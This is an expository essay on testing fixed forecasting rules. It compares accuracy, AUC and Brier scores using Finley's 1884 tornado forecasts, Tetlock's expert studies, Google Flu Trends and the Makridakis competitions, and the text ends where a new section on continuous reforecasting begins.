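# Testing whether fixed forecasting heuristics still discriminate between outcomes

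## Fixed forecasting rules and what it means for one to discriminate

A forecasting heuristic is a rule of thumb for judging what will happen. It is a fixed heuristic, or fixed rule, if its user chooses its form in advance and does not change it as news arrives. Most fixed rules are one of three kinds. A constant answer is the same in every case. For example, someone who blames every smoke alarm on burnt toast always predicts that there is no fire. An extrapolated trend projects recent change forward, as when a parent expects a child to grow as much next year as this year. A threshold rule gives one answer when an indicator is below a set value and another when it is above. Examples include expecting ice on the windscreen whenever the evening temperature drops below zero, and expecting a recession once short-term interest rates rise above long-term ones.

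A fixed rule keeps the same form, but its numbers can be frozen or refitted. A parent who measures six centimetres of growth one year and adds six centimetres every year after that is using a frozen rule. If the parent measures again each birthday and extends the latest year's growth, the rule is refitted, which keeps the straight line but changes its slope. The householder could likewise keep a tally and replace "never" with "once in four hundred alarms", and the driver could move the cut-off to two degrees after a winter of wrong forecasts. In continuous reforecasting, the forecaster revises the forecast, by judgement or with a model, whenever relevant information arrives, until the question resolves. A parent doing this would act at once on a doctor's remark that a sixteen-year-old has nearly stopped growing. The refitted rule cannot use the remark, and reflects the slowdown only a year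 later, when the parent measures again.

Growth that stops is a simple case of what statisticians call a structural break, a lasting change in the process that generates the outcomes, after which old relationships no longer hold. Forecasters disagree about how to handle this risk. Some keep the rule anyway, some revise it continuously, and some monitor it and replace it when it fails. All of them need a way to tell whether a rule still works. Counting how often it was right can be badly misleading, even though it is the most natural test.

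### Finley's tornado forecasts

The standard demonstration uses fifteen rules for forecasting tornadoes that Sergeant John Finley of the US Army Signal Corps drew up in February 1884. The first is the presence of a well-defined area of low pressure, and *Finley's Rules*, from the US weather agency NOAA, reprints them all. From March to May, Finley studied the surface weather maps twice a day and marked each of 18 districts as favourable or unfavourable to tornadoes, usually for the next eight hours. *The Finley Affair* (Murphy, 1996) treats the two labels as forecasts of "tornado" and "no tornado" and pools the results, and its counts match the totals of Finley's monthly figures.

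| | Tornado followed | No tornado followed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast "tornado" | 28 | 72 | 100 |
| Forecast "no tornado" | 23 | 2,680 | 2,703 |
| Total | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

Finley was right 2,708 times out of 2,803, or 96.6% of the time. Two months after he published, the geologist G. K. Gilbert pointed to a "serious fallacy" in that figure. Anyone who forecast "no tornado" every time, without looking at a map, would have scored higher on the same measure, with 2,752 correct forecasts, or 98.2%.

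A correct "no tornado" on a quiet day counts as much toward accuracy as a correct warning. Quiet days outnumber tornadoes by 54 to 1, so they determine the result. Murphy reports a better test from the German meteorologist Wladimir Köppen, who suggested checking whether different weather follows different forecasts. Köppen compared two sets of temperature forecasts for Hamburg in the summer of 1883. Cold weather followed 50% of the month-ahead forecasts of warm weather and 54% of the month-ahead forecasts of cold weather, so it was about equally likely after either. For the daily forecasts, the figures were 8% and 95%.

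Finley's forecasts pass this test because a tornado followed 28% of his warnings but only 0.9% of his all-clears. The test cannot be applied to the constant answer, because there is no second answer to compare.

### Hit rate, false-alarm rate and AUC

Köppen sorted cases by the forecast. Sorting them by what happened instead gives the usual definition of discrimination, which is how much a forecaster's answers differ between cases where the event happens and cases where it does not. The hit rate is the share of events that the forecaster predicted. Finley predicted 28 of 51, or 55%. The false-alarm rate is the share of non-events for which the forecaster predicted an event. Finley's was 72 of 2,752, or 2.6%. A forecaster whose two rates are equal has no discrimination, however high or low the rates are.

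The false-alarm rate is easy to confuse with the false-alarm *ratio*, the share of warnings not followed by a tornado, which for Finley was 72%. CAWCR's *Finley (1884) Tornado Forecasts*, a teaching page from an Australian weather research centre, makes this mistake when it puts the odds at roughly 45 to 1 that one of his tornado forecasts would be a hit rather than a false alarm. The actual odds were 28 to 72. As Stephenson (2000), *Use of the "Odds Ratio" for Diagnosing Forecast Skill*, explains, the 45 is the odds of a warning when a tornado came (1.22) divided by the odds of a warning when none did (0.027).

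AUC, short for "area under the curve", combines the two rates into one number. The curve plots the hit rate against the false-alarm rate as the forecaster moves from issuing almost no warnings to issuing them all the time. *Receiver operating characteristic (ROC) movies, universal ROC (UROC) curves* (Gneiting and Walz, 2019) gives an equivalent definition that is easier to work with. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen event received a higher forecast than a randomly chosen non-event, with a tie counting as half.

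Finley's 51 tornado cases and 2,752 quiet ones make 140,352 such pairs. In 75,040 of them (28 × 2,680) he warned of the tornado and not of the quiet case. In 1,656 (23 × 72) he had them the wrong way round. In the other 63,656 he gave both cases the same answer. His AUC is therefore (75,040 + 31,828) / 140,352, or 0.76. Someone who always answers "never" ties every pair and scores exactly 0.5, the same as random guessing. When a forecaster has only two answers to give, a shortcut leads to the same place:

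AUC = (1 + hit rate − false-alarm rate) / 2

By November 1884, the philosopher C. S. Peirce had proposed the difference between the two rates as a score. Finley's score was 0.523, which Peirce interpreted as the fraction of forecasts an infallible forecaster would have to make to produce Finley's table if a random guesser made the rest.

Stephenson shows that accuracy can rise while discrimination falls. If Finley had tossed a coin after each tornado forecast and kept the forecast only on heads, his accuracy would have gone up, even though he would have been throwing away information at random.

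| Forecaster | Correct | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finley | 96.6% | 55% | 2.6% | 0.76 |
| Finley with about half his warnings dropped by coin toss | 97.4% | 27% | 1.3% | 0.63 |
| "Never a tornado" | 98.2% | 0% | 0% | 0.50 |

The AUC of 0.76 is uncertain because it rests on only 51 tornadoes. Stephenson gives the hit rate a 95% margin of 13 percentage points either way and Peirce's difference a standard error of 0.069, which implies an AUC between about 0.69 and 0.83. These margins treat the cases as independent, but one of Finley's rules, as listed by NOAA, was that tornadoes frequently occur in groups. The true margins are therefore probably wider, though hardly wide enough to include 0.5. Finley also thought his roughly 800 reporting stations were too few to cover the territory, and some of his 72 false alarms may have been tornadoes that nobody reported.

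AUC averages performance over every possible cut-off for issuing a warning, but a user normally cares about only one. Two forecasters can have the same AUC even if one does much better at, for instance, very low false-alarm rates (tutorials in *Data, Numbers, and Geometry*, 2026). AUC also doesn't show where to set the cut-off or measure whether the stated probabilities are accurate.

### Calibration and the Brier score

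AUC depends only on the order of the forecasts, so any rescaling that keeps the order leaves it unchanged. Gneiting and Walz list this among its key properties. Finley would still have scored 0.76 if he had replaced "tornado" with 90% or 3% and "no tornado" with any lower probability. AUC therefore does not measure calibration, which is the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. A forecaster is well calibrated if events given a 30% chance happen about 30% of the time.

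The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, responds to calibration and discrimination together. It is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, coded 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, and lower is better. A forecaster who gives rain 70% scores 0.09 if it rains and 0.49 if it stays dry. In 1973 Allan Murphy, who later wrote the history of the Finley affair, split the score into three parts:

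Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Reliability and resolution are computed by grouping the cases by the forecast they received. Reliability is the average squared gap between the probability stated for a group and the frequency of the event in that group. Lower scores are better, despite the name, and zero is perfect. Resolution is the average squared gap between each group's frequency and the base rate, the share of all cases in which the event happened. Both averages weight the groups by size. Uncertainty is the base rate multiplied by one minus the base rate, so it depends only on the events and not on the forecasts.

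Finley's two answers make two groups. The base rate is 51 / 2,803, or 1.82%, which puts uncertainty at 0.0182 × 0.9818 = 0.0179. For resolution, the warnings had a frequency of 0.280 and the all-clears 0.0085, so

resolution = [100 × (0.280 − 0.0182)² + 2,703 × (0.0085 − 0.0182)²] / 2,803 ≈ 0.0025

Finley's answers thus account for about 14% of the uncertainty. This is low beside an AUC of 0.76 because tornadoes are so rare that even a district he warned was more likely than not to have none. The mathematician M. H. Doolittle got the same proportion, 0.142, in 1885 with an algebraically equivalent formula.

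Reliability depends on the probabilities we assign to Finley's words. If "tornado" means 100% and "no tornado" means 0%, reliability is 0.0186 and his Brier score is 0.0339. Always forecasting 0% scores 0.0182, so he again does worse than that constant forecast. If his answers mean 28% and 0.9%, reliability falls to zero and his score to 0.0153, which beats both the constant 0% and the best possible constant, 1.8%, which scores 0.0179. The second reading is closer to what he wrote, since "favourable to tornadoes" doesn't claim certainty. But it slightly overstates his skill, because the percentages come from the same spring they are scored on. A proper backtest would take them from an earlier season.

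Anyone with a record of past cases can repair a rule's bad calibration by assigning new probabilities to its answers. But this cannot create resolution if outcomes occur with the same frequencies whichever answer the rule gives.

### How a rule can lose one and keep the other

The table illustrates the possibilities with an invented threshold rule. In the first period, the indicator is above the threshold in 50 of 100 cases, and the event occurs in 18 of them. It is below the threshold in the other 50, and the event occurs in 2 of them. The forecaster therefore assigns the event a probability of 36% when the indicator is above the threshold and 4% when it is below. The remaining rows show four possible later periods, each with another 100 cases. The last column gives the score of someone who knew the new base rate and assigned it to every case.

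| Period | Forecasts | Events | Calibrated? | AUC | Brier score | Brier score of base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original period | 36% for 50 cases, 4% for 50 | 18 and 2 | Yes | 0.75 | 0.134 | 0.160 |
| Events half as common, rule frozen | 36% for 45, 4% for 55 | 9 and 1 | No | 0.75 | 0.094 | 0.090 |
| Every case above the line, rule frozen | 36% for 100 | 36 | Yes | 0.50 | 0.230 | 0.230 |
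| Indicator no longer informative, rule frozen | 36% for 50, 4% for 50 | 10 and 10 | No | 0.50 | 0.186 | 0.160 |
| Indicator no longer informative, rule refitted | 20% for 100 | 20 | Yes | 0.50 | 0.160 | 0.160 |

When events become half as common, the rule keeps its discrimination but loses its calibration. It still flags 90% of events and 40% of non-events, but the 36% probability it gives flagged cases should now be 20%. Refitting the probabilities fully restores calibration. The Brier score improves from 0.134 to 0.094, but only because it is easier to score well when events are rare, and a forecaster who gave every case 10% would have done better still. Comparing Brier scores across different sets of cases can therefore be misleading, though they are comparable on the same set.

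The opposite failure, in which forecasts are calibrated but don't discriminate, can happen in two ways. In the first, conditions change until every case falls on the same side of the rule's threshold, so the rule gives them all 36%. That forecast is still calibrated, and the relationship between indicator and event may be as strong as before, but the rule no longer separates one case from another. In the second, the indicator stops carrying information and a forecaster refits the rule. The refitted rule gives every case 20%, and 20% of cases turn out to be events, so a check of calibration alone would find no fault. Even without refitting, the original rule can pass a careless check that only compares its average forecast with the overall frequency. Both are 20%, although each of the two probabilities the rule assigns is wrong.

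### Turning an extrapolated number into a yes or no

Constant answers and threshold rules can be scored directly. A trend rule predicts a number, such as next year's height or sales, so calculating its hit rate requires first defining an event. The usual solution is to choose a cutoff and define the event as the outcome reaching it. Gneiting and Walz illustrate this with a Mayo Clinic trial, in which each patient's survival time in days is converted into whether the patient survived for four years.

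Suppose a planner assumes that each of twenty towns will grow over the next five years as it did over the last five, and wants to predict which towns will pass 100,000 people. The crudest method is to count an extrapolation above 100,000 as "yes" and anything lower as "no", which yields four counts like Finley's. This discards information, because a forecast of 101,000 counts the same as one of 300,000. AUC requires only a ranking, so the planner can order the towns by extrapolated population and calculate how often a town that passed the line ranks above one that did not. A Brier score requires probabilities, which the planner can estimate from the rule's typical past error. If the errors follow a bell curve centered on zero with a standard deviation of 10,000, a town extrapolated to 105,000 has about a 69% chance of passing the line.

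The AUC depends on the cut-off used to divide outcomes into two groups. Gneiting and Walz call such cut-offs artificial and propose computing an AUC at every possible cut-off and taking a weighted average. In their simulation with a single cut-off, predictors with correlations of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2 with the outcome had AUCs of 0.91, 0.72 and 0.61, so an AUC in the low 0.70s reflects a moderate relationship.

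Two problems are specific to testing trend extrapolation. First, if some of the towns have 5,000 people and others 500,000, almost any rule will rank them well, including the rule that nothing will change, so a high AUC is not evidence that extrapolation helps. The fair comparison is with the no-change forecast on the same towns. Second, the AUC depends on how the question is worded. Under the rule "the trend will continue", the answer to "will this town pass 100,000?" varies between towns, but the answer to "will this town keep growing at its recent pace?" is always yes. The rule's AUC on the latter question is therefore 0.5, even if the trend has held for fifty years.

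### The rock and the cost of a miss

The blogger Scott Alexander wrote an essay about people who always give the same answer. In one example, a guard at a shop that thieves rarely target learns to assume every noise is the wind, and he is right 99.9% of the time. Alexander argues that the guard's employer could replace him with a rock with "there are no robbers" written on it. Alexander tells the same story about a doctor, a futurist, a hurricane forecaster and an island queen's volcano experts. In the terms above, all of them have near-perfect accuracy and an AUC of 0.5.

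Alexander objects partly to the wasted wages, but he worries more about false confidence. Someone who is 99.9% sure may become 99.999% sure after hearing several experts agree, even though the experts have only repeated the rule that produced the 99.9%. He also argues that because false alarms are more common than misses, though less important, people who never raise an alarm look more accurate over any reasonable period. On his island, the queen punishes the honest volcanologists for their false alarms and promotes the ones who secretly consult the rock, until the volcano erupts and kills everyone. The experts are employed only to avoid the rare miss, but the accuracy measure that decides their careers gives it almost no weight.

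Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Rock is Strong*, replies that warnings also do harm, and that the rock's answer is often good enough once that harm is counted. His doctor sees two patients an hour over a forty-year career, or 160,000 people, of whom perhaps three die of a cancer she missed, and one of those three could not have been saved anyway. He weighs the two preventable deaths against all the needless tests and treatments that the other patients avoided. His verdict on the hurricane forecaster who never warns depends on how often a hurricane follows other forecasters' warnings. If the rate is only 2%, ships should sail despite the warnings and the forecaster has helped the town, but if it is 20%, he should have lost his job.

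Mowshowitz's condition can be expressed arithmetically. If a precaution costs C and prevents a loss of L, it is worth taking when the probability of the event exceeds C / L. In Finley's districts that probability was 28% after a warning and 0.9% after an all-clear. The forecasts were useful to a farmer whose precautions cost a tenth of what they would save, because he should have acted only after a warning. A farmer whose precautions cost half of what they would save should never have acted, so "never a tornado" served him just as well. One whose precautions cost a two-hundredth should have taken them every day. This is why Stephenson insists that Finley's forecasts had skill but not necessarily value, while noting that missing a tornado generally does more damage than a false warning. By 1890 a writer named Nichols, whom Murphy quotes, had already argued that the more important the event,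 the smaller the probability that justifies a warning. The Signal Service instead banned the word "tornado" from official forecasts, according to NOAA, because of gaps in the observing network and fear of mass panic, so the forecasts never mentioned tornadoes, whatever the risk.

Some of Mowshowitz's reply is less convincing. He expects proper scoring to catch the futurist who denies every change, because the first change to arrive will make his Brier score "explode". But over 1,000 questions with one event, a forecaster who gives 0% throughout scores 0.001000, barely worse than the 0.000999 of one who gives the correct base rate of 0.1%. A logarithmic score would catch the futurist, because it penalises a 0% forecast without limit when the event happens. Mowshowitz also defends the guard on the ground that a man with a rock will still investigate if he hears glass smashing. That seems true,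 but a guard who does so has stopped following the fixed rule and is adding the discrimination that Alexander found missing.

Much of the disagreement depends on whether one assumes that the warning signs are informative. Alexander stipulates that the lava changes colour slightly before an eruption, so an honest expert could beat the rock. Mowshowitz suspects that forecasters who warn of hurricanes weeks ahead do little better than a shaman throwing bones. He makes an exception for dangers such as an engineered plague or an unsafe artificial general intelligence that kills everyone, where L is so large that even a 2% warning deserves a response. A track record also helps least in these cases. If a hurricane comes once every twenty years, a forecaster's hit rate after two decades is either 0% or 100%, and his AUC depends on how he ranked a single week.

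## The case for keeping a simple rule fixed

Most defenders of fixed rules favour rules that use new data, such as last week's sales or last year's growth, but always treat it in the same simple way. They argue that a forecaster who is free to adjust will adjust to chance as well as to real change, and that these adjustments often add more error than they remove.

### Bias and variance

Statisticians express the argument by splitting the average squared error of a numerical forecast into three parts:

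average squared error = bias² + variance + noise

Bias is the forecast's average error in one direction. Variance is how much the forecast would change if chance had produced different past data. Noise is the randomness of the outcome itself, which no forecaster can remove.

Suppose a shop's annual sales rise by £1,000 a year on average, but the yearly change varies randomly, with a standard deviation of £4,000. Measured in thousands of pounds, the noise has a variance of 4² = 16. A manager who always forecasts no change has a bias of 1 and no variance. A manager who forecasts the average of the last *n* yearly changes has no bias, but her estimate has a variance of 16/*n*.

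| Years of past data | Error of "no change" | Error of the refitted trend |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 + 0 + 16 = 17 | 0 + 4 + 16 = 20 |
| 16 | 1 + 0 + 16 = 17 | 0 + 1 + 16 = 17 |
| 64 | 1 + 0 + 16 = 17 | 0 + 0.25 + 16 = 16.25 |

The shop's sales are rising, so the no-change forecast is wrong, but it has the smaller error until the other manager has sixteen years of data. If sales had no trend, estimating one would add 16/*n* to the unavoidable squared error of 16, a proportional increase of 1/*n*. Armstrong (1984), in *Forecasting by Extrapolation*, cites a proof by Ledolter and Abraham that unnecessary parameters raise the squared error by this proportion.

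The advantage disappears when real change is large compared with the noise. If the shop's average growth jumps to £6,000 a year, the error of "no change" rises to 36 + 16 = 52, while the error of a four-year average returns to 20 once four years have passed. Armstrong reports a simulation by Kahl and Ledolter in which methods that kept adapting their parameters helped when the parameters really varied, but otherwise reacted to noise. In another simulation, by Bunn, errors grew when the model was either too complex or too simple for the situation.

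A forecast with a smaller squared error does not always discriminate better. Suppose half the shops in a chain grow by £1,000 a year, half shrink by £1,000, and head office wants to know which will sell more next year than this year. "No change" still has an error of 17, against 20 for the four-year average. But it gives every shop the same forecast, so its AUC is 0.5, while ranking the shops by their four-year averages gives about 0.55. A bias that all cases share doesn't affect AUC because it doesn't change their order, whereas variance does change the order. A simple rule therefore improves discrimination if it removes that variance, but destroys it if it also removes the differences between cases.

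### Tetlock's extrapolation algorithms

The best-known evidence that simple rules can beat people comes from *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), in which the psychologist Philip Tetlock scored about 28,000 forecasts by 284 experts. According to Collins in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, each question had three possible outcomes, and the expert divided ten points among them. For example, the outcomes might be that a country's GDP growth would be below 1.75%, between 1.75% and 3.25%, or above 3.25%.

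Tetlock compared the experts with several mechanical forecasters. A "chimp" gave each outcome a one-third chance. Base-rate rules used the frequency of each outcome in comparable cases. Extrapolation algorithms predicted that the recent past would continue, for example that a country growing at 4% would stay in the top band. More elaborate models, called generalised autoregressive distributed lag models, predicted a variable from its own past values and those of related variables.

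Tetlock scored calibration and discrimination separately. The chimp, which assigns equal probability to each of three outcomes, is perfectly calibrated because exactly one of them happens, but it has no discrimination. A base-rate rule is calibrated as long as the base rates hold. It separates common outcomes from rare ones, but it gives the same forecast for every country in a reference class. Extrapolation can distinguish between those countries because their recent pasts differ.

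According to Collins, the experts barely beat the chimp, lost to the extrapolation algorithms, and lost by far more to the elaborate models. Other summaries rate the experts more favorably. Cato Unbound's *About this Issue* describes the average expert as only slightly worse than extrapolation, and the better group of experts as sometimes narrowly ahead of it. LeCompte writes in *Expert Political Judgment*, a chapter-by-chapter review, that the average forecaster beat or tied some of the algorithms. The better group were "foxes", who draw on many ideas and readily change their minds. They scored higher on both calibration and discrimination than "hedgehogs", who apply one big idea everywhere.

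Some of the experts' deficit came from poor calibration. LeCompte notes that forecasters gave too much probability to change and too little to the status quo, and that specialists did this more than well-informed outsiders. Recalibration could have corrected that part of the deficit. It is less clear how far extrapolation beat the experts on discrimination, since the comparisons in circulation usually combine calibration and discrimination scores. The results support formulas over unaided judgement, but they don't show that simpler formulas are better, because the elaborate models did best.

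The economist Bryan Caplan, writing at Econlib (2007), objects that Tetlock's questions were "too hard for experts, and too easy for chimps". Tetlock left out what he called dumb questions, and the fixed answer bands stopped the chimp from predicting anything absurd, such as GDP growth of a million per cent. Easy questions would have raised the experts' discrimination, just as mixing villages with cities makes any population forecast look better. But they would also have raised the algorithms' scores, so the objection weakens the comparison with chimps much more than the comparison with extrapolation.

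The experts also had little reason to try hard. In *Forecasting Tournaments*, Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014) point out that the experts were promised anonymity and that the study had no public winners or losers. Tetlock's later Good Judgment Project changed those conditions. Even after that project, Tetlock said in a class published by Edge (2015) that on five-year questions, the forecasters who beat random guessing still did no better than simple extrapolation.

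Over longer periods, a forecast of "nothing will change" can usually be right and still fail to distinguish likely changes from unlikely ones. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues compared forecasts from 1988 and 1997 with outcomes 25 years later. They chose outcomes that changed in 5% to 25% of cases, so always forecasting no change would have been right at least 75% of the time. But that forecast would have given Pakistan and Iceland the same chance of becoming a nuclear power, although, as they note, Pakistan was obviously the greater risk. Specialists beat generalists at predicting the spread of nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to borders. The samples were small, and the study compared two groups of people without testing an algorithm, but the result suggests that experts can sometimes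 see differences between cases that a constant forecast ignores.

Some political questions also lack the inputs a formula needs, such as a data series for extrapolation or a class of past cases for a base rate. Mellers, McCoy and Tetlock, in *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting*, call geopolitics "algorithm-unfriendly" because the data are hard to quantify and it is often unclear which past cases are comparable.

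### One week of flu data against fifty million searches

Flu forecasting lets us compare a simple rule with a statistical model instead of human judgement. Google Flu Trends used people's searches to estimate the share of US doctor visits that were flu-related. Its engineers picked 45 variables out of 50 million search queries and trained the model on data from 2003 to 2007. In 2007–08 its estimates had a correlation of 0.97 with figures from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), but it missed the 2009 swine flu outbreak. Google expanded it to about 160 variables, after which it overestimated flu in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011 to September 2013. Google updated it twice more before shutting it down in 2015.

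Katsikopoulos, Şimşek and colleagues (2022), in *Transparent modeling of influenza incidence*, compared Google's estimates with the recency heuristic, which predicts that this week's share of flu-related visits will equal last week's. The heuristic has no parameters to estimate. They tested it on every week for which Google's estimates exist, from 18 March 2007 to 9 August 2015. They also tested a two-parameter regression on the same CDC figure, refitting the regression every week. The table gives the average absolute error in percentage points.

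| Method | Final CDC figures | CDC figures as first published |
|---|---|---|
| Recency heuristic | 0.20 | 0.27 |
| Regression refitted weekly | about 0.20 | 0.24 |
| Google Flu Trends | 0.38 | 0.42 |

The heuristic was also more accurate than Google's model in most weeks in each of the ten US surveillance regions. Katsikopoulos and colleagues give three reasons. Google's model had learned to predict flu in winter, so it underestimated the summer wave of 2009. Its errors grew as its first two versions aged. And people who had only read about flu in the news also searched for it.

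The second column of the table is closer to a real backtest, because CDC revises its reports after the week is over and a forecaster at the time would have had only the first version. On those figures the refitted regression has a smaller average error than the frozen heuristic, although the heuristic remains ahead on median relative error. The result appears only in a footnote, but it bears directly on whether to refit. (The two columns are not comparable with each other, since the first-published figures are missing for several summers.)

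The researchers answered four commentaries in *Reply to commentaries on "Transparent modelling of influenza incidence"* (2022), which introduces a trend-recency heuristic that predicts the latest change will repeat. If flu accounted for 2.6% of visits two weeks ago and 3.0% last week, the recency heuristic forecasts 3.0% and the trend-recency heuristic 3.4%. An intermediate model adds only a fraction of the latest change. The researchers estimated this fraction as 0.44 from the three years before the test, which gives a forecast of about 3.2% in this example. Both models that use the trend had only slightly lower average error than the recency heuristic, and trend-recency had a higher percentage error.

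The commentator Castle gave a theoretical reason for the heuristic's success. Suppose a series that has hovered around 10 suddenly shifts to around 20. A model whose forecasts revert to 10 will keep forecasting too low, while the recency heuristic forecasts about 20 after one new observation. Castle proved a result of this kind for a model that would have been optimal if the average had not changed. She also cited cases in which complex models adapted better than simple ones, and argued that modellers can limit overfitting by keeping only predictors with extremely strong statistical support. Katsikopoulos and colleagues reply that cutting 50 million search terms to the best 45 did not prevent Google's forecasts from failing. That is a fair point about Google, but it doesn't show that strict selection of predictors fails in general.

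Google Flu Trends was a poor example of a well-maintained updating model. Google revised it only three times in eight years, and for two of those years its estimates were too high almost every week. A forecaster who compared each estimate with the CDC report that followed would have noticed within a couple of months and lowered the estimates. The weekly regression is a much fairer comparison, and it matched the heuristic or did slightly better. The heuristic is accurate because it uses recent data. When the researchers instead predicted each week from the same week a year earlier, the average error was 0.73 points, almost twice Google's. The flu study therefore supports keeping the form of a rule simple, but not ignoring new data.

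Timing also favoured the heuristic. CDC publishes last week's figure on a Friday, so the heuristic can't forecast "this week" until the week is almost over, whereas Google updated its estimate daily. On a Monday, a user of the heuristic would have had only the figure from two weeks before. Another commentator, Moss, doubted that recency alone would stay accurate for forecasts further ahead.

All these flu results concern average error. Katsikopoulos and colleagues warn against using correlation instead, because predictions of 2, 3, 4 and 5 correlate perfectly with outcomes of 12, 13, 14 and 15. But those predictions also rank the outcomes perfectly and would have an AUC of 1 at any cut-off. Google's persistent overestimates greatly increased its average error, but may have affected its ranking of bad and mild weeks much less. A hospital could not tell from the published errors which of the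 two methods would better identify the worst weeks.

Other heuristics that the researchers cite come closer to testing discrimination because they answer yes-or-no questions. The hiatus heuristic predicts that a customer will buy again only if their last purchase was within a set period. Managers at an airline and a clothing firm set that period at nine months. The heuristic misclassified 23% of the airline's customers and 17% of the clothing firm's, while a statistical model fitted to past purchases misclassified 27% and 25%. The two tied at an online CD shop. But these figures measure accuracy, and as with Finley's tornado forecasts, always predicting that no customer would return might have scored just as well.

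Tennis is a cleaner case because each match has one winner and one loser, so always giving the same answer doesn't help. Picking the winner from a pair is also very close to what AUC measures. The recognition heuristic predicts that a player whose name the forecaster knows will beat one whose name is unfamiliar. In the 2005 Wimbledon men's singles, it picked about 70% of winners, as many as the official seedings did.

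### Armstrong, Green and the Makridakis competitions

In the early 1960s J. Scott Armstrong was an engineer at Eastman Kodak, where one long-serving employee forecast orders for colour prints by judgement. Armstrong replaced the judgement with exponential smoothing, which averages past values and gives recent ones more weight, and found it more accurate for almost every item. Two decades later he collected 39 studies that compared simple and sophisticated ways of extending a series. The difference was negligible in 21 of them, sophisticated methods did better in 11, and simple methods did better in 7. He then discounted three of the 11 because later work had challenged them, and three more because the "sophisticated" method was exponential smoothing, which was already available before 1960. This left five studies in which sophisticated methods did better and seven in which simple ones did.

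The count of five against seven supports Armstrong's modest conclusion that the extra effort had brought almost no benefit, but it is no evidence that simple methods are better. He admits that his ratings of sophistication were subjective, and the discounting applied only to results on one side. His tally of methods whose parameters adapt to new data bears more directly on whether to refit. Four studies favoured these methods, three found no difference and three found them less accurate. Reanalysis later undermined three of the four favourable findings. Yet he also thought forecasters should make adjustments by hand when other evidence clearly shows a change, such as a new tax law.

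The statistician Spyros Makridakis tested the methods on a larger scale. He and Michèle Hibon compared forecasts for 111 series in 1979, and in 1982 he organised a competition over 1,001 series in which experts ran each method. Neither study gave much support to using more sophisticated methods. When McLaughlin reanalysed 15 of the methods, a seasonally adjusted version of "next period will equal this one" won nine of 15 comparisons.

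Makridakis's third competition, in 2000, produced similar results, but the ones that followed did not, although Katsikopoulos and colleagues describe them that way. In the fourth, in 2018, entrants forecast 100,000 series. The winner combined exponential smoothing with a neural network, though the entries that used only machine learning did worse than a plain average of three smoothing methods. In the fifth, in 2020, entrants forecast sales of Walmart products, and machine-learning methods took the leading places. This is consistent with the bias and variance argument, because a model that learns from thousands of related series at once has far more data for each parameter, like the manager with 64 years of records instead of four. Ben Taieb and Taylor, two of the commentators on the flu study, suggested that models trained this way might beat simple heuristics even when conditions change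 quickly.

Armstrong's later work with Kesten Green argued more strongly for simplicity. Their 2015 review of 97 comparisons, cited by Katsikopoulos and colleagues, found that complex methods had on average 27% more error than simple ones. In *Forecasting Methods and Principles*, Armstrong and Green call regression models with many variables, neural networks and "big data analytics" unsuited for forecasting. The results of the fifth competition are hard to reconcile with such a general claim. Their case for simplicity still allows forecasts to respond to news, because the methods they recommend include prediction markets, where prices move whenever traders learn something. In one comparison they report, the markets' errors were 28% smaller than those of a no-change model.

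The competitions and extrapolation studies mostly measured how far forecasts were from the actual values. They show that a simple rule can be accurate on average, but not how well it discriminates between outcomes.

### Rules as advance commitments

A fixed rule can be worth keeping even if it forecasts no better than its rivals, because other people can check it. Anyone with the latest CDC report can work out the recency heuristic's forecast. Google never published the search terms behind its model, so nobody outside the company could reproduce the estimates. Katsikopoulos and colleagues consider a model transparent only if its users can understand, memorise, teach and apply it, and they regard this transparency as a right in a democracy when models affect the public.

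A forecaster also cannot easily reinterpret a fixed rule after the event. Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues note that "might happen" can mean a probability anywhere from 0.1 to 0.9, and that forecasters whose predictions look wrong claim the event almost happened or will happen later. Tetlock's experts, who were free to revise their beliefs, also did so unevenly. According to LeCompte, hedgehogs moved their beliefs by 80% of the amount that probability theory prescribes when they turned out to be right, but by only 19% when they were wrong. Foxes moved by about 60% in both cases. Many experts also remembered giving higher probabilities to what happened than they had.

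A formula also keeps answers about different periods consistent. If the chance of a nuclear war is 1% each year, independent of other years, the chance of at least one in a century is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63.4%. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues describe the shortcuts people take instead, such as adding the yearly figures to get 100% or averaging them to get 1%.

Finally, a fixed rule lets people settle a decision before anyone has a stake in reopening it. A town council that decides in April to evacuate the riverside whenever the water reaches five metres doesn't have to argue with hotel owners in August. AI developers rely on the same reasoning when they name in advance the capabilities that will trigger extra safeguards.

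These advantages depend on keeping the definition of the predicted event fixed as well as the rule. The historian Allan Lichtman devised a checklist for US presidential elections from the results of 1860 to 1980, and has kept it fixed since 1984. Katsikopoulos and colleagues credit it with predicting every election since then correctly, but no single definition of winning makes both its 2000 and 2016 forecasts correct. In 2000 it predicted a win for Al Gore, who won the popular vote but lost the presidency, and in 2016 for Donald Trump, who lost the popular vote but won the presidency. In 2024 Lichtman forecast a victory for Kamala Harris, who lost on either definition. Tetlock's own long-range questions had a milder form of the problem, since the researchers had not specified clearly enough what would count as a declared nuclear power.

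Outsiders can check a forecast even if it doesn't come from a fixed rule. Someone who publishes a dated probability every morning is just as easy to score, and participants in forecasting tournaments revise freely while the organisers keep the record. Binding a decision in advance does require a fixed rule, but the decision stays bound even if the rule stops working. Suppose a council has committed to evacuating the riverside whenever the river reaches five metres. If engineers deepen the channel so that this level no longer causes flooding, the council will keep evacuating until somebody has the authority to change the threshold.

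## The case for revising forecasts continuously

The engineers who deepened the channel know that five metres of water no longer means a flood, but the council's rule does not account for this. Supporters of continuous reforecasting want forecasters to use such evidence as soon as it arrives. Their main argument is mathematical. If new evidence is free and a forecaster interprets it correctly, a forecast that uses it cannot have a worse expected score than one that ignores it.

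### What a single revision is worth

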